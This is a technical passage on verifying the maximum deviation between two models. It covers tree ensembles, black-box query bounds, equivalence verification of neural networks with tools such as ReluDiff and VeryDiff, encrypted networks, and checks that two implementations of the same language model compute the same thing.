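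| Branch | Possible ensemble scores | Reference score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 40% | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Debt up to 40% | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Debt above 40%, high income | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Debt above 40%, low income | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Debt 40% to 50%, high income | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Debt above 50%, high income | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

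The bound of 0.60 in the top row is too high because it combines tree 2's score for debt up to 50% with tree 3's score for debt above 60%. Once the search has chosen a leaf in tree 2, this combination is no longer possible. For high earners with debt ratios between 40% and 50%, only one leaf of tree 3 remains, so the clique is complete and the deviation is exactly 0.50. All the other open branches have upper bounds of 0.40, so the search can discard them, and the maximum deviation is 0.50. Of the 16 ways to choose one leaf from each of the four trees, eight are possible, but the search had to complete only one.

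The lender could also have stopped early. At any point in the search, the maximum is at least the largest deviation found so far. It is at most the highest bound among the open branches, or the largest deviation found if that is higher. After the first two rows, for example, the lender would know that the maximum is no more than 0.60. Researchers call these limits *anytime bounds* because they are valid whenever the search stops and can only improve as it continues.

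### Problems in the published algorithm

Step 3 differs from Wei and colleagues' formula. For each remaining tree, their formula picks the leaf that produces the largest deviation when added on its own to the leaves chosen so far. If $D$ is the absolute difference, this can select a high leaf in one tree and a low leaf in another, which can cancel. Suppose the chosen leaves match the reference exactly and two trees remain. One can add 3 or −2, and the other 2 or −3. The formula selects 3 and −3, which gives a supposed upper bound of 0. If the leaves worth 3 and 2 are compatible, however, the true deviation is 5.

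Devos and colleagues avoid this problem by searching in one direction at a time. To find how far one model's output can rise above another's, they take the highest compatible leaves for one model and the lowest for the other. To find the largest absolute difference, an analyst can search in both directions, or track both ends of the range as in step 3.

The pseudocode in Wei and colleagues' appendix has a separate problem. Their main text describes the correct rule, which is to stop exploring a branch when its upper bound is below the best deviation found. The pseudocode instead compares the best deviation with a single running upper bound for the entire search. This running bound starts at 0, rises whenever a branch has a higher bound, and never falls.

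In the loan example, the running number would reach 0.60 at the first branch and stay there. Since 0.60 is above 0.50, the program would still explore the branches with bounds of 0.40, which only wastes time. At the end it would report a maximum between 0.50 and 0.60, even though the search had already established that the maximum is exactly 0.50.

Stopping early can cause a more serious error. If the program began with applicants whose debt ratio is up to 40%, the running number would be 0.40. Stopping it before it reached the other reference leaf would give an upper bound of 0.40, which is below the true maximum. Wei and colleagues recommend starting with the leaves that have the highest bounds. If the program sorts the leaves of the starting tree this way, its first number is an upper bound for all of them, and stopping early is safe as long as the leaves' bounds are correct.

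The researchers stopped each search after two hours and used the best bounds found by then. They did not publish their code with the paper, so readers cannot check which version of the algorithm produced those bounds. Anyone who implements the method should calculate the upper bound from the branches still open, as Devos and colleagues do.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* computes an upper bound differently, by merging trees. The method starts with the sum of each tree's largest output, which can be far too high, and then replaces small groups of trees with lists of their possible leaf combinations. In the example of trees A and B, two combinations remain after merging, each with a sum of 1, so the upper bound falls from 2 to 1. Merging all the trees gives the exact maximum, but the lists soon become very long, so in practice people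 stop after a few rounds.

The paper tests merging on the related problem of finding the smallest change to an input that flips the ensemble's decision. For an ensemble trained on HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, an exact MILP method took 68 minutes per input. Merging took 1.3 seconds and gave a lower bound that averaged 79% of the exact distance. Across nine datasets, this average ranged from 66% to 100% for ordinarily trained ensembles.

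Devos and colleagues point out that merging has few stages (at most seven for 100 trees joined in pairs), each much harder than the last. Their tool, Veritas, uses a search like the one in the loan example. By default, such a search may find no complete clique, and so no lower bound, until it has the exact answer. Veritas therefore starts by giving less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. This favours partial cliques that are nearly complete, so the search produces actual inputs early.

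The tool also handles a more general problem than robustness, which Devos and colleagues define as searching for two inputs that maximise the difference between two models' outputs, subject to any constraints the user sets. If the two inputs must be the same, the result is the maximum deviation with a signed difference. They therefore posed the computational problem two years before Wei and colleagues used it to assess safety against a trusted reference.

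To compare Veritas with merging, Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 problems for each of four datasets. The ensembles had between 25 and 500 trees, and each tool had 30 seconds to find the largest output within randomly chosen ranges of the features. Veritas solved three to five times as many problems exactly, and its upper bound was better every time. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95% of problems on three datasets and in 69% on HIGGS.

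A gap of that size can still be too wide to be useful. If the upper bound on the maximum deviation were 0.80 and the lower bound 0.40, a lender would not know whether the two models' largest disagreement was moderate or almost complete. The gap tended to be wider for larger ensembles and deeper trees.

The size of the search region also affects running time. A robustness check covers only inputs near one data point, so most leaves can be ruled out at the start. Devos and colleagues describe finding the largest output over the whole input space as the hardest verification task in terms of the number of possible solutions. That is the same as finding how far an ensemble can rise above a constant reference, so short running times in robustness tests are a poor guide to how long a search for the maximum deviation will take. If the certification set is a union of small balls, each search is easier,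 but there may be thousands of them. The analyst can save time by keeping the largest deviation found so far and skipping any ball whose upper bound is below it.

According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), the time needed for exact verification grows exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, were usually faster to verify than random forests. But the models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the training method may not explain the difference in speed.

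Several newer tools deal with related questions. Kumar mentions a method for the search described earlier, which looks for pairs of inputs that differ only in chosen features but receive opposite predictions. The method combines two types of solver and can handle ensembles of 800 trees. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) introduces BoxQTE, which divides the work between processors and gives anytime bounds on measures of fairness. Naik and colleagues' tool XCount estimates how many regions of the input space contain inputs whose output shifts too much when a protected attribute such as race changes. It was about ten times faster than other counting methods on 3,194 test problems, with ensembles of up to 100 trees.

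These tools solve different problems, so we cannot tell from their speeds whether any of them would beat Veritas at finding a maximum deviation. Counting could still be a useful addition to the maximum. A lender that finds a deviation of 0.50 might also want to know whether it occurs in one small region or in thousands.

### Comparing two ensembles

Wei and colleagues describe their search method with a single tree as the reference model. With a small change, it can also compare two ensembles, such as an online retailer's recommendation model before and after retraining. The analyst reverses the sign of every leaf value in the old ensemble and pools the trees of both models. The largest output of the combined ensemble is the furthest the new score can rise above the old one, and the smallest output is the furthest it can fall below. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* uses the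 same method to compare an ensemble's scores for two classes.

A random forest averages its trees, so the analyst first divides each leaf value by the number of trees in that forest. Boosted models for yes-or-no questions usually add up log-odds, so the result, $M$, is a difference in log-odds. The formula $\tanh(M/4)$ from the previous section converts it to an upper bound on the difference in probability.

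The combined graph has about twice as many trees, which makes the search harder. However, a retrained ensemble could have much larger differences from the old one than their accuracies suggest, and here neither model is simple enough for a person to read.

Researchers who shrink tree ensembles already search for disagreements between the original ensemble and the smaller one. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) presents a method that removes trees from a boosted ensemble and reweights the rest. Vidal and Ferry explain that the method repeatedly looks for an input that the smaller ensemble classifies differently, then adjusts the weights to correct it. When no such input exists, the two models make the same decision on every possible input.

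That certificate covers only decisions, so a lender that uses scores to set credit limits would still need to find the maximum deviation. *PINE* (2026) requires the two models to agree only on inputs that resemble the data, which could exclude the rare inputs that matter most in a safety assessment.

### Searching with queries alone

A lender may buy credit scores from a company that does not reveal its model. The lender can submit an applicant's details and compare the score with the one from its own reference model, but it can't see any trees or formulas. The largest difference it finds through queries is therefore only a lower bound on the maximum deviation.

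To choose the queries well, Wei and colleagues draw on research on *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which someone must decide which options to try and learns only the results of those they choose. One method from this field, *hierarchical optimistic optimisation* (HOO), divides the certification set into smaller and smaller regions and gives each an optimistic estimate of the highest deviation inside it. The estimate starts from the region's average result so far and adds an allowance for having few results, because outputs may be partly random, and another for the region's size, because large regions have more room for higher values.

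In each round, the search starts from the whole set and repeatedly moves into the part with the higher estimate. When it reaches an unexplored region, it queries an input there, divides the region and updates the estimates. Most queries fall in regions with high results, but a region with few queries keeps a large allowance, so the search eventually returns to it.

*Simple regret* measures how far the search falls short. Let $\Delta(x) = f(x) - f_0(x)$, let $\Delta^*$ be its maximum over the certification set, and let $x_q$ be the input that the search selects after $q$ queries. The simple regret is

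$$r_q = \Delta^* - \Delta(x_q)$$

If the true maximum is 0.65 and the search has found 0.60, the regret is 0.05. Since $\Delta$ is a signed difference, the analyst needs one search for its maximum and another for its minimum.

When both models are black boxes, Wei and colleagues apply an existing result for HOO:

$$r_q \le O\left(\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{\frac{1}{v+2}}\right)$$

The *near-optimality dimension* $v$ describes how quickly more small balls fit into the nearly optimal part of the set as the balls shrink. For a single sharp peak, the number of balls can stay about the same, in which case $v$ is 0 and the regret falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of queries. If many very different inputs have nearly the highest deviation, $v$ is larger and the bound falls more slowly. The result also assumes a weak form of smoothness, roughly that the deviation doesn't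 drop too steeply around its maximum.

Wei and colleagues get another bound for two interpretable models. They assume that the analyst can divide the inputs of each model into a small number of pieces and that, within each piece, the output changes at a limited rate:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le c \cdot \ell(x,y)^\beta$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance between two inputs, $c$ limits the rate of change, and $\beta$ is the order of smoothness. A function that meets this condition is *Lipschitz* of order $\beta$. In a decision tree, each leaf is a piece, and $c$ is 0 because the output is constant within each leaf. A linear model is a single piece with $\beta = 1$.

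Overlapping the two models' pieces gives $\pi$ pieces in which the difference between the models is also Lipschitz. If the analyst divides the queries equally, each piece receives $q/\pi$ of them. The near-optimality dimension within a piece is at most $d/\beta$, where $d$ is the number of features, and putting this into the exponent gives

$$r_q \le O\left(\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{d+2\beta}}\right)$$

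With $\beta = 1$ and 10 features, the exponent is $1/12$, so halving the bound takes $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times as many queries. An analyst who has made 1,000 queries would need about 4 million to halve the bound and about 17 billion to halve it again. With two features, the exponent is $1/4$, and each halving takes 16 times as many queries.

If only one of the models is a black box, Wei and colleagues still use the bound for two black boxes, because the unknown model's output could change abruptly anywhere. They see the difference between the two bounds as a benefit of interpretability.

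### Why queries cannot certify a maximum

A regret bound describes how the error shrinks as queries accumulate, but an analyst cannot use it to determine how large the error is after a particular search. The $O$ notation omits a constant factor that depends on the unknown function. For a black box, the analyst also does not know $v$ or whether the deviation is smooth enough around its maximum for the result to apply.

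Suppose a model has nine features and the analyst divides each into 10 ranges, making a billion cells. The model agrees with the reference in all of them except one, where the deviation is 0.90. The chance that a million random queries include that cell is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.001$$

or 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, the analyst sees a million deviations of zero. It would take about 3 billion random queries to have a 95% chance of finding the faulty cell.

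Choosing queries more cleverly would not help much here. HOO uses high results to decide where to look next, but every query outside the faulty cell returns zero, so the results give no clue to where the cell is. More generally, after any finite number of queries over a continuous range of inputs, another model could match all the answers so far and behave completely differently elsewhere. Without further knowledge, the only upper bound comes from the range of possible outputs. For the old debt tree, this is the bound of 0.90 from the first loan example, and queries cannot lower it unless they cover every case.

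Real models can have very narrow faults too, as the breast-mass ensemble described earlier did.

An analyst can still use random queries to bound how common large deviations are. If a million independent queries find no deviation above 0.10, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that such deviations affect fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn in the same way. Unlike the maximum deviation, this bound depends on how the analyst draws the inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe a similar use of sampling in VeriFair, a tool that checks fairness between groups with high-probability guarantees. Sampling suits that task because group fairness depends on rates, such as the share of each group that a lender approves. A very rare input can determine the maximum deviation but hardly affects these rates.

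### Upper bounds from a known rate of change

If the analyst knows how quickly the deviation can change, each query also limits the deviation at nearby inputs. Suppose two models use only the debt ratio, which runs from 0% to 100%, and their deviation changes by at most 0.01 per percentage point. The analyst splits the debt ratio into ranges and queries the midpoint of each. Adding the most the deviation could rise between the midpoint and either end gives an upper bound for that range.

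| Debt ratio | Deviation at the midpoint | Largest possible rise | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.42 | 0.125 | 0.545 |
| 75% to 100% | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.325 |

After the first two queries, the maximum is between 0.30 and 0.55. The analyst then divides the upper half and finds a deviation of 0.42. The maximum therefore cannot be at a ratio below 50%, where the deviation is at most 0.35, or above 75%, where it is at most 0.325. The maximum is now between 0.42 and 0.545, and more queries in the remaining range would narrow these bounds further. The upper bound is certain here because the known limit on the rate of change applies to all the inputs between the queries.

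With more features, the number of queries quickly becomes impractical. Suppose the analyst scales each feature from 0 to 1, divides it into 10 equal intervals and queries the centre of every resulting cell. No input is then more than 0.05 away from a queried one on any feature. If the deviation changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any feature, then

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)) \le \max_{\text{queried } x} D(f(x), f_0(x)) + 0.05L$$

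With 10 features, this grid has $10^{10}$ points. At 1,000 queries a second, checking them all would take about 116 days. Reducing the added margin from $0.05L$ to $0.025L$ would require 20 points per feature and about 1,000 times as many queries. The analyst can skip regions whose upper bounds are already low, as in the debt example. But if the deviation is nearly the same everywhere, there are few regions to skip.

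The analyst also has to know $L$. If the two models have known limits $L_1$ and $L_0$, and $D$ is the absolute difference, then $L_1 + L_0$ is a safe value for $L$. Estimating $L$ from queries is not safe, because the queries may miss the steepest change. In the example with a billion cells, an analyst who made a million queries would most likely see no change in the deviation. Tree ensembles have no finite limit unless they are constant, because their scores jump at the thresholds.

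The company that supplies a black-box model could prove a limit on the model's rate of change and share that limit with the lender without revealing the rest of the model. This is easiest for *Lipschitz neural networks*, which are designed to have such a limit.

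## Bounding the difference between two neural networks

A lender might replace a large neural network with a smaller, faster one and want to know how far the two networks' scores can differ. Wei and colleagues left this comparison to future work, but other researchers were already studying it under the name *equivalence verification*, mostly to check pruned or compressed networks. Their tools can prove upper bounds on the maximum deviation, though only for networks far smaller than a modern language model.

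### Epsilon-equivalence

A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each *neuron* in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed *weights*, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. Most of this research uses the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Two networks are *epsilon-equivalent* on a set of inputs $C$ if

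$$\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|_p < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in C$$

For networks with one output, this means that the absolute difference is always less than $\varepsilon$. With several outputs and $p = \infty$, every output differs by less than $\varepsilon$. If the deviation function uses the same norm, proving epsilon-equivalence proves that $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the maximum deviation. An input that breaks the condition shows that the maximum deviation is at least $\varepsilon$. An analyst who has a proof for 0.10 and a counterexample for 0.05 therefore knows that the maximum is between those values, and can try 0.075 next.

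In principle, the analyst could find the exact maximum for ReLU networks. Each neuron is on if its input sum is positive and off otherwise. Once the analyst fixes which neurons are on, both networks are linear, and linear programming can find the largest difference for that pattern. But two networks with 100 neurons each have $2^{200}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{60}$. Although many are impossible, as with combinations of leaves in a tree ensemble, far too many usually remain to check.

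According to Teuber and colleagues, deciding whether two ReLU networks are epsilon-equivalent is coNP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running both networks on it, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists. Proving a single network robust is also coNP-complete, so comparing two networks is no harder in this theoretical sense, although in practice it has needed different tools.

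A typical robustness check tests whether a network's output stays close to $f(x_i)$, its output at a data point $x_i$, for all inputs within a small distance of $x_i$. This is a maximum deviation problem in which the reference model always returns $f(x_i)$, so bounding one network's output is enough. When the reference is another network, its output also changes with the input, and the analyst needs to know how the two outputs vary together.

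### Why bounding each network separately fails

Suppose an analyst has proved that two networks each return scores between 0 and 1. These ranges alone allow the first to return 1 when the second returns 0, so the analyst can conclude only that the scores differ by at most 1. The bound is still 1 if the networks are identical and the maximum deviation is zero, because the calculation ignores that both networks receive the same input.

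*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of two functions, $2.1x$ and $2x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The first has outputs between −2.1 and 2.1 and the second between −2 and 2, so subtracting the ranges gives a possible difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is $0.1x$, which is never more than 0.1.

A simple way to bound the difference between two networks is to combine them into one network that sends the same input to both halves and subtracts their outputs. An ordinary verifier can then bound the result. But verifiers usually have to approximate when a neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. Each approximation loses some information about how the two halves are related, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

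Paulsen and colleagues tested this by combining a network with an exact copy of itself. The verifier ReluVal ran for several hours without proving that the difference was close to zero. Another verifier, DeepPoly, could not prove it however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

### Carrying the difference through the layers

ReluDiff introduced *differential verification*, which bounds the difference between matching neurons at every layer instead of subtracting only at the end. Let $y$ and $y_0$ be the values that reach a layer in the assessed and reference networks, and let $\Delta = y - y_0$. If the layers have weights $W$ and $W_0$ and constants $b$ and $b_0$, the difference between their sums is

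$$(Wy + b) - (W_0 y_0 + b_0) = W\Delta + (W - W_0)\,y_0 + (b - b_0)$$

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the difference that arises in this layer. If the networks are identical, every term is zero at every layer. If their weights are similar, the new differences are small even when the values are large.

The ReLU comes next. The effect on the difference depends on what the analyst knows about the two neurons.

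| Sums in the two matching neurons | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Both always negative | Zero |
| Both always positive | Unchanged |
| One always positive, the other always negative | The positive neuron's value, with a plus or minus sign |
| One always negative, the other uncertain | The uncertain neuron's output, with a plus or minus sign |
| One always positive, the other uncertain | Needs a new approximation |
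| Both uncertain | Needs a new approximation |

The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers or reverses their order, so the difference after it lies between zero and the difference before it, even when both neurons are uncertain. For example, if two neurons' sums could each be anywhere between −100 and 100 but are never more than 0.1 apart, their outputs are also never more than 0.1 apart.

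ReluDiff puts lower and upper limits on the difference, and these limits can depend on the inputs. If the resulting bound is too high, the tool divides the input region and analyses each part separately. In a smaller region, more neurons are always on or always off, so the tool needs fewer approximations. Paulsen and colleagues tried to prove 842 statements about networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and no other tool proved more than 413.

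#### Zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, represents the possible values with *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes each value as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 is written as $0.5 + 0.5e_1$. If two values contain the same unknown, subtracting one from the other accounts for how they vary together.

VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for the difference between them. Applying a layer's weights to a zonotope introduces no error. But a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative is not linear, so VeryDiff replaces it with a straight line and adds a new unknown to cover the error.

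Suppose the assessed network multiplies $x$ by 2.1, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by 3.0. The reference does the same with 2 and 3.1. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, we can write it as $e_1$. The sums are then $2.1e_1$ and $2e_1$, and their difference is $0.1e_1$. Both neurons are uncertain. With VeryDiff's formulas, the difference after the ReLU is $0.05e_1 + 0.05e_2$, and the reference neuron's output is $0.5 + e_1 + 0.5e_3$. The difference between the final outputs is

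$$3.0\,(0.05e_1 + 0.05e_2) - 0.1\,(0.5 + e_1 + 0.5e_3) = -0.05 + 0.05e_1 + 0.15e_2 - 0.05e_3$$

The unknowns can move this value by at most 0.25 in either direction, so it lies between −0.30 and 0.20.

| Method | Bounds on the final difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the two output ranges | −6.2 to 6.3 |
| Subtracting two separate zonotopes | −3.15 to 3.20 |
| Carrying the difference as a simple range | −0.50 to 0.30 |
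| Carrying the difference as a zonotope | −0.30 to 0.20 |
| The same, after splitting the inputs at $x = 0$ | 0 to 0.10 |

The last row is exact. Below zero, both neurons are off and both networks return 0. Above zero, both neurons are on and the networks return $6.3x$ and $6.2x$, so the maximum deviation is 0.10, at $x = 1$.

Separate zonotopes give loose bounds on the difference because each network has its own unknown for the ReLU error, and the two errors can take opposite values. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two copies of one small network. Subtracting the separate zonotopes allows a difference of up to 1, while the zonotope for the difference gives exactly 0. The example uses a larger error term than VeryDiff's formula requires, but the smaller term would still allow a difference of up to 0.5.

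If the bound is below $\varepsilon$, VeryDiff has proved the networks epsilon-equivalent on that region. Otherwise, it halves the region along the input it estimates to have the most influence and repeats the analysis on both halves. It may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. The two networks must have the same number of layers, but one can have narrower layers than the other.

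### What VeryDiff proved

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned networks, which have had some of their neurons removed, using the original networks as references. One group of 45 networks advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. Each original has five inputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, and pruning removed 5% to 30% of the neurons. The researchers checked whether any output of a pruned network could differ from the original's by 0.05 or more within input regions from earlier research.

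Another test compared a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, using two hidden layers of 100 neurons, to a version with 5% of its neurons removed. The limit here was 1.0. The regions surrounded 100 reference images. In some regions, every pixel could change slightly. In others, between 15 and 24 chosen pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed.

The table shows how many of the 306 collision-avoidance problems and 701 digit problems each tool solved, with a limit of two minutes per problem.

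| Tool | Collision avoidance: proved | Collision avoidance: counterexample | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff found the most proofs in both tests. On the digits, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, probably because it starts with a fast search for inputs that break the condition. An analyst who wants upper and lower bounds on the maximum deviation would benefit from using both tools. Marabou returned 13 false counterexamples, so any counterexample a tool reports is worth checking by running the networks on it.

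VeryDiff's median speedup was more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons with other tools, and 4.5 times in the ninth, against ReluDiff's successor NeuroDiff. These figures cover only problems that both tools solved, so they exclude any on which the slower tool ran out of time.

Teuber and colleagues switched off the zonotope for the difference to see how much it contributed. Without it, VeryDiff proved 23 of the digit problems instead of 352, and 149 of the collision-avoidance problems instead of 150. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so a tool can divide the region finely enough to make up for poor bounds, which it cannot do with the digit networks' 784 inputs. The method also helps less when the weights differ more or the networks have more layers.

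These proofs cover much less than the certification set that a safety assessment would need, because a bound proved for inputs close to 100 particular images does not apply to other images. The limit of 1.0 on the digit networks' raw scores is also fairly loose. If each score can change by up to 1.0, the gap between two classes' scores can change by up to 2.0, which multiplies the odds of one class against the other by as much as 7.4.

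### Equal decisions instead of close scores

Many users of a classifier care only about which class has the highest score. Two networks are *top-1 equivalent* on a set of inputs if they choose the same class for every input in it. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. When they used VeryDiff to try to prove equivalence, carrying the difference through the layers made the tool slower and reduced the number of proofs from 895 to 885 in one test and from 1,433 to 1,401 in another.

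Top-1 equivalence requires the two networks to predict the same class even where the reference's top two scores are nearly equal. As with a decision threshold, a bound on the difference guarantees the same prediction only where the reference's top class has a large enough lead, so even a very small bound cannot guarantee it in the closest cases.

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the two networks to choose the same class only where the reference is confident. The networks convert raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into confidences with the *softmax* function, which divides $e^{z_i}$ by the sum of all the $e^{z_j}$. If the confidence in class $i$ is at least $\delta$, then for every other class $j$,

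$$z_i - z_j \ge \ln\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)$$

At 90% confidence, the lead is at least 2.2. A proof can use this lead as a margin, so a good bound on the difference becomes useful again.

The condition on the lead is exact for two classes, but with more classes it also admits some inputs on which the reference's confidence is below the threshold. For example, with five classes and a threshold of 90%, a lead of 2.2 over each of the other four classes can correspond to a confidence of only 69%. A proof is still valid because it covers more inputs than necessary, but the tool may report a counterexample on which the reference's confidence is too low.

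The test for this property used small networks that sort particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. The networks have 16 inputs and either two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons each or four hidden layers of 20 each. Teuber and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and then trained the networks further. The input regions were much larger than in the digit test, and in the largest, each input could vary by three standard deviations.

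VeryDiff proved 77 of 1,600 problems, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, and was a median of 324.5 times faster on the problems that both solved. Another 1,427 problems had real counterexamples. Some of the pruned networks had accuracy as low as 33%, compared with about 75% for the originals, so disagreements were to be expected. In one of the better cases, VeryDiff took five minutes to prove that a network with 10% of its neurons removed chose the same class as the original wherever the original was at least 90% confident.

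This property is useful when people act only on confident predictions, but it does not bound the maximum deviation. The pruned network could be 25% confident where the reference is 99% confident, as long as the same class has the highest score. The property also does not constrain the pruned network on inputs where the reference is unsure, and these may include the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

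### Encrypted copies of a network

One recent use of differential verification comes close to computing a full maximum deviation, because it gives an upper bound on the difference between two networks that holds for every allowed input. With *homomorphic encryption*, a server can run a neural network on a person's encrypted data without decrypting it. The most common version for neural networks can add and multiply encrypted numbers but cannot compute a ReLU. Engineers therefore replace each ReLU, or a smooth alternative such as GELU, with a polynomial that is close to it within a chosen range. Outside that range, the polynomial's error quickly becomes very large.

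Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) show in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* that choosing the ranges from sample data is dangerous. They set the ranges for a digit-recognition network with one dataset and then ran it on another. For 5.18% of the new images, some value inside the network left its range. For a network that classifies photographs, no image in a new dataset caused this at first, but 46.7% did after a search had rotated the images slightly and added faint noise.

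They instead prove a range for every neuron, fit the polynomials to those ranges, and use an extended version of VeryDiff to bound the difference between the polynomial network and the original, which is the reference model here. The table shows the upper bounds they proved for networks with each activation function.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Typical outputs | Upper bound with ReLU | Upper bound with GELU |
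|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 96 | −5 to 4 | 0.75 | 0.000004 |
| Digits, four layers | 1,024 | −32 to 25 | 2.93 | 0.0003 |
| Digits, six layers | 1,536 | −40 to 25 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
| Photographs, smaller network | 1,692 | −16 to 17 | 49.08 | 0.93 |
| Photographs, larger network | About 3,100 | −15 to 20 | 111.40 | 18.64 |

GELU does much better because polynomials can approximate a smooth curve more closely than one with a sharp corner. For the credit network, the bound is so low that the encrypted version is practically interchangeable with the original. For the larger photograph network, both bounds are too large to be useful. The ReLU bound is more than three times the range of typical outputs, even though the polynomial version is about as accurate as the original. The true maximum may be far lower, but the method cannot prove it.

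The bounds leave out the small random error that encryption adds. Kern and colleagues measured this error on samples and found it was at most about 0.0001 for the networks in the table. They also trained the networks with a penalty on large weights, which made the proofs easier. An analyst assessing a network that someone else has already trained may not be able to do this.

### One network and two inputs

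Athavale and colleagues use the same approach to compare a network with itself on two slightly different inputs. Their tool, TwoSafe, tries to prove that the network puts two inputs in the same class whenever they are close together and it is confident about both. A stricter version requires confidence about only one of them. Either proof covers every pair of nearby inputs in a large region, while an ordinary robustness check covers only the surroundings of chosen data points.

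The difference between the two inputs no longer starts at zero, so the researchers had to change how the zonotopes begin. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, and the two versions may differ by 0.1. They write the inputs as

$$0.5 + 0.45e_1 + 0.05e_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 + 0.45e_1 + 0.05e_3$$

The shared unknown $e_1$ moves both inputs together, and the other two move them up to 0.1 apart.

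The largest network they tested has 500 hidden neurons and recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor readings. TwoSafe proved the stricter version for the entire normalised input range in 1.4 seconds, for changes of up to 0.001 and confidence above 60%. The earlier tool they compared it with ran out of memory, and its developers had tested it on networks with no more than 15 neurons. A collision-avoidance network was much harder, and the proof took almost two hours at a confidence of 70%.

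These results show that a proof can cover a whole input range with hundreds of features, but they do not bound the deviation from a reference model. The activity network was again trained with a penalty on large weights, and the networks are still tiny by current standards.

### Large language models

Language models have billions of weights, which is too many for VeryDiff, but researchers have begun to compare different programs that run the same model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a model from two widely used software libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. Both versions have the same weights, but vLLM rearranges the calculations to make them faster, which can introduce mistakes that cause no visible failure.

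The tool EMERGE runs both programs on the same inputs and records the intermediate values. Where two values match to within a small tolerance, it looks for a general rule that would explain the match. For example, multiplying by a table of weights gives the same result as multiplying by its transpose if the program also swaps the rows and columns back. Once EMERGE accepts a rule, it treats the two steps as equal and moves on to the steps that depend on them. If it can connect the two programs' final outputs in this way, it reports that the programs are equivalent.

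It did so for models from five families, the largest of which had 12 billion parameters and took about six minutes. It also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new ones. In one, vLLM left out an adjustment that the Qwen model needs only for texts longer than its basic limit, so a short test prompt would never have revealed the mistake.

EMERGE can report "equivalent" without a full proof. It accepted 86 rules across the five models, counting repeats. A solver proved 64 of them, but the other 22 only passed random tests. Most of these involve operations whose inner workings EMERGE cannot analyse, such as fast versions of attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. If any of the 22 is wrong, so is the conclusion. EMERGE also covers only the paths through the program that its test inputs trigger, and Zhan and colleagues attribute two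 of the three missed bugs to branches that never ran.

Even a complete proof would show only that two programs carry out the same calculation, so if the original model gives dangerous advice, an equivalent program does too. The method also can't compare a model with a retrained version, because different weights produce different intermediate values from the start.

For two models with different weights, an analyst can still search for prompts on which they differ most. The deviation function could be the largest difference in the probability that they give to any next word. As with any black-box search, the result is only a lower bound on the maximum deviation. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about $10^{94}$ prompts that are 20 fragments long. An analyst with access to the weights can follow the direction in which the difference grows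 fastest, as Kern and colleagues did to find their rotated images, but this still does not produce an upper bound.

### Proofs about real numbers and deployed software

Most proofs about neural networks treat them as functions of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after almost every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a property proved for the mathematical network may therefore not hold for the network people use.

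In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because the computer cannot store $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds the 1 away. In double precision, it gives 1. The order of the steps matters too. In double precision with downward rounding, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Processors that compute parts of a sum in parallel may add them in a different order each time, so the same network can return slightly different outputs for the same input.

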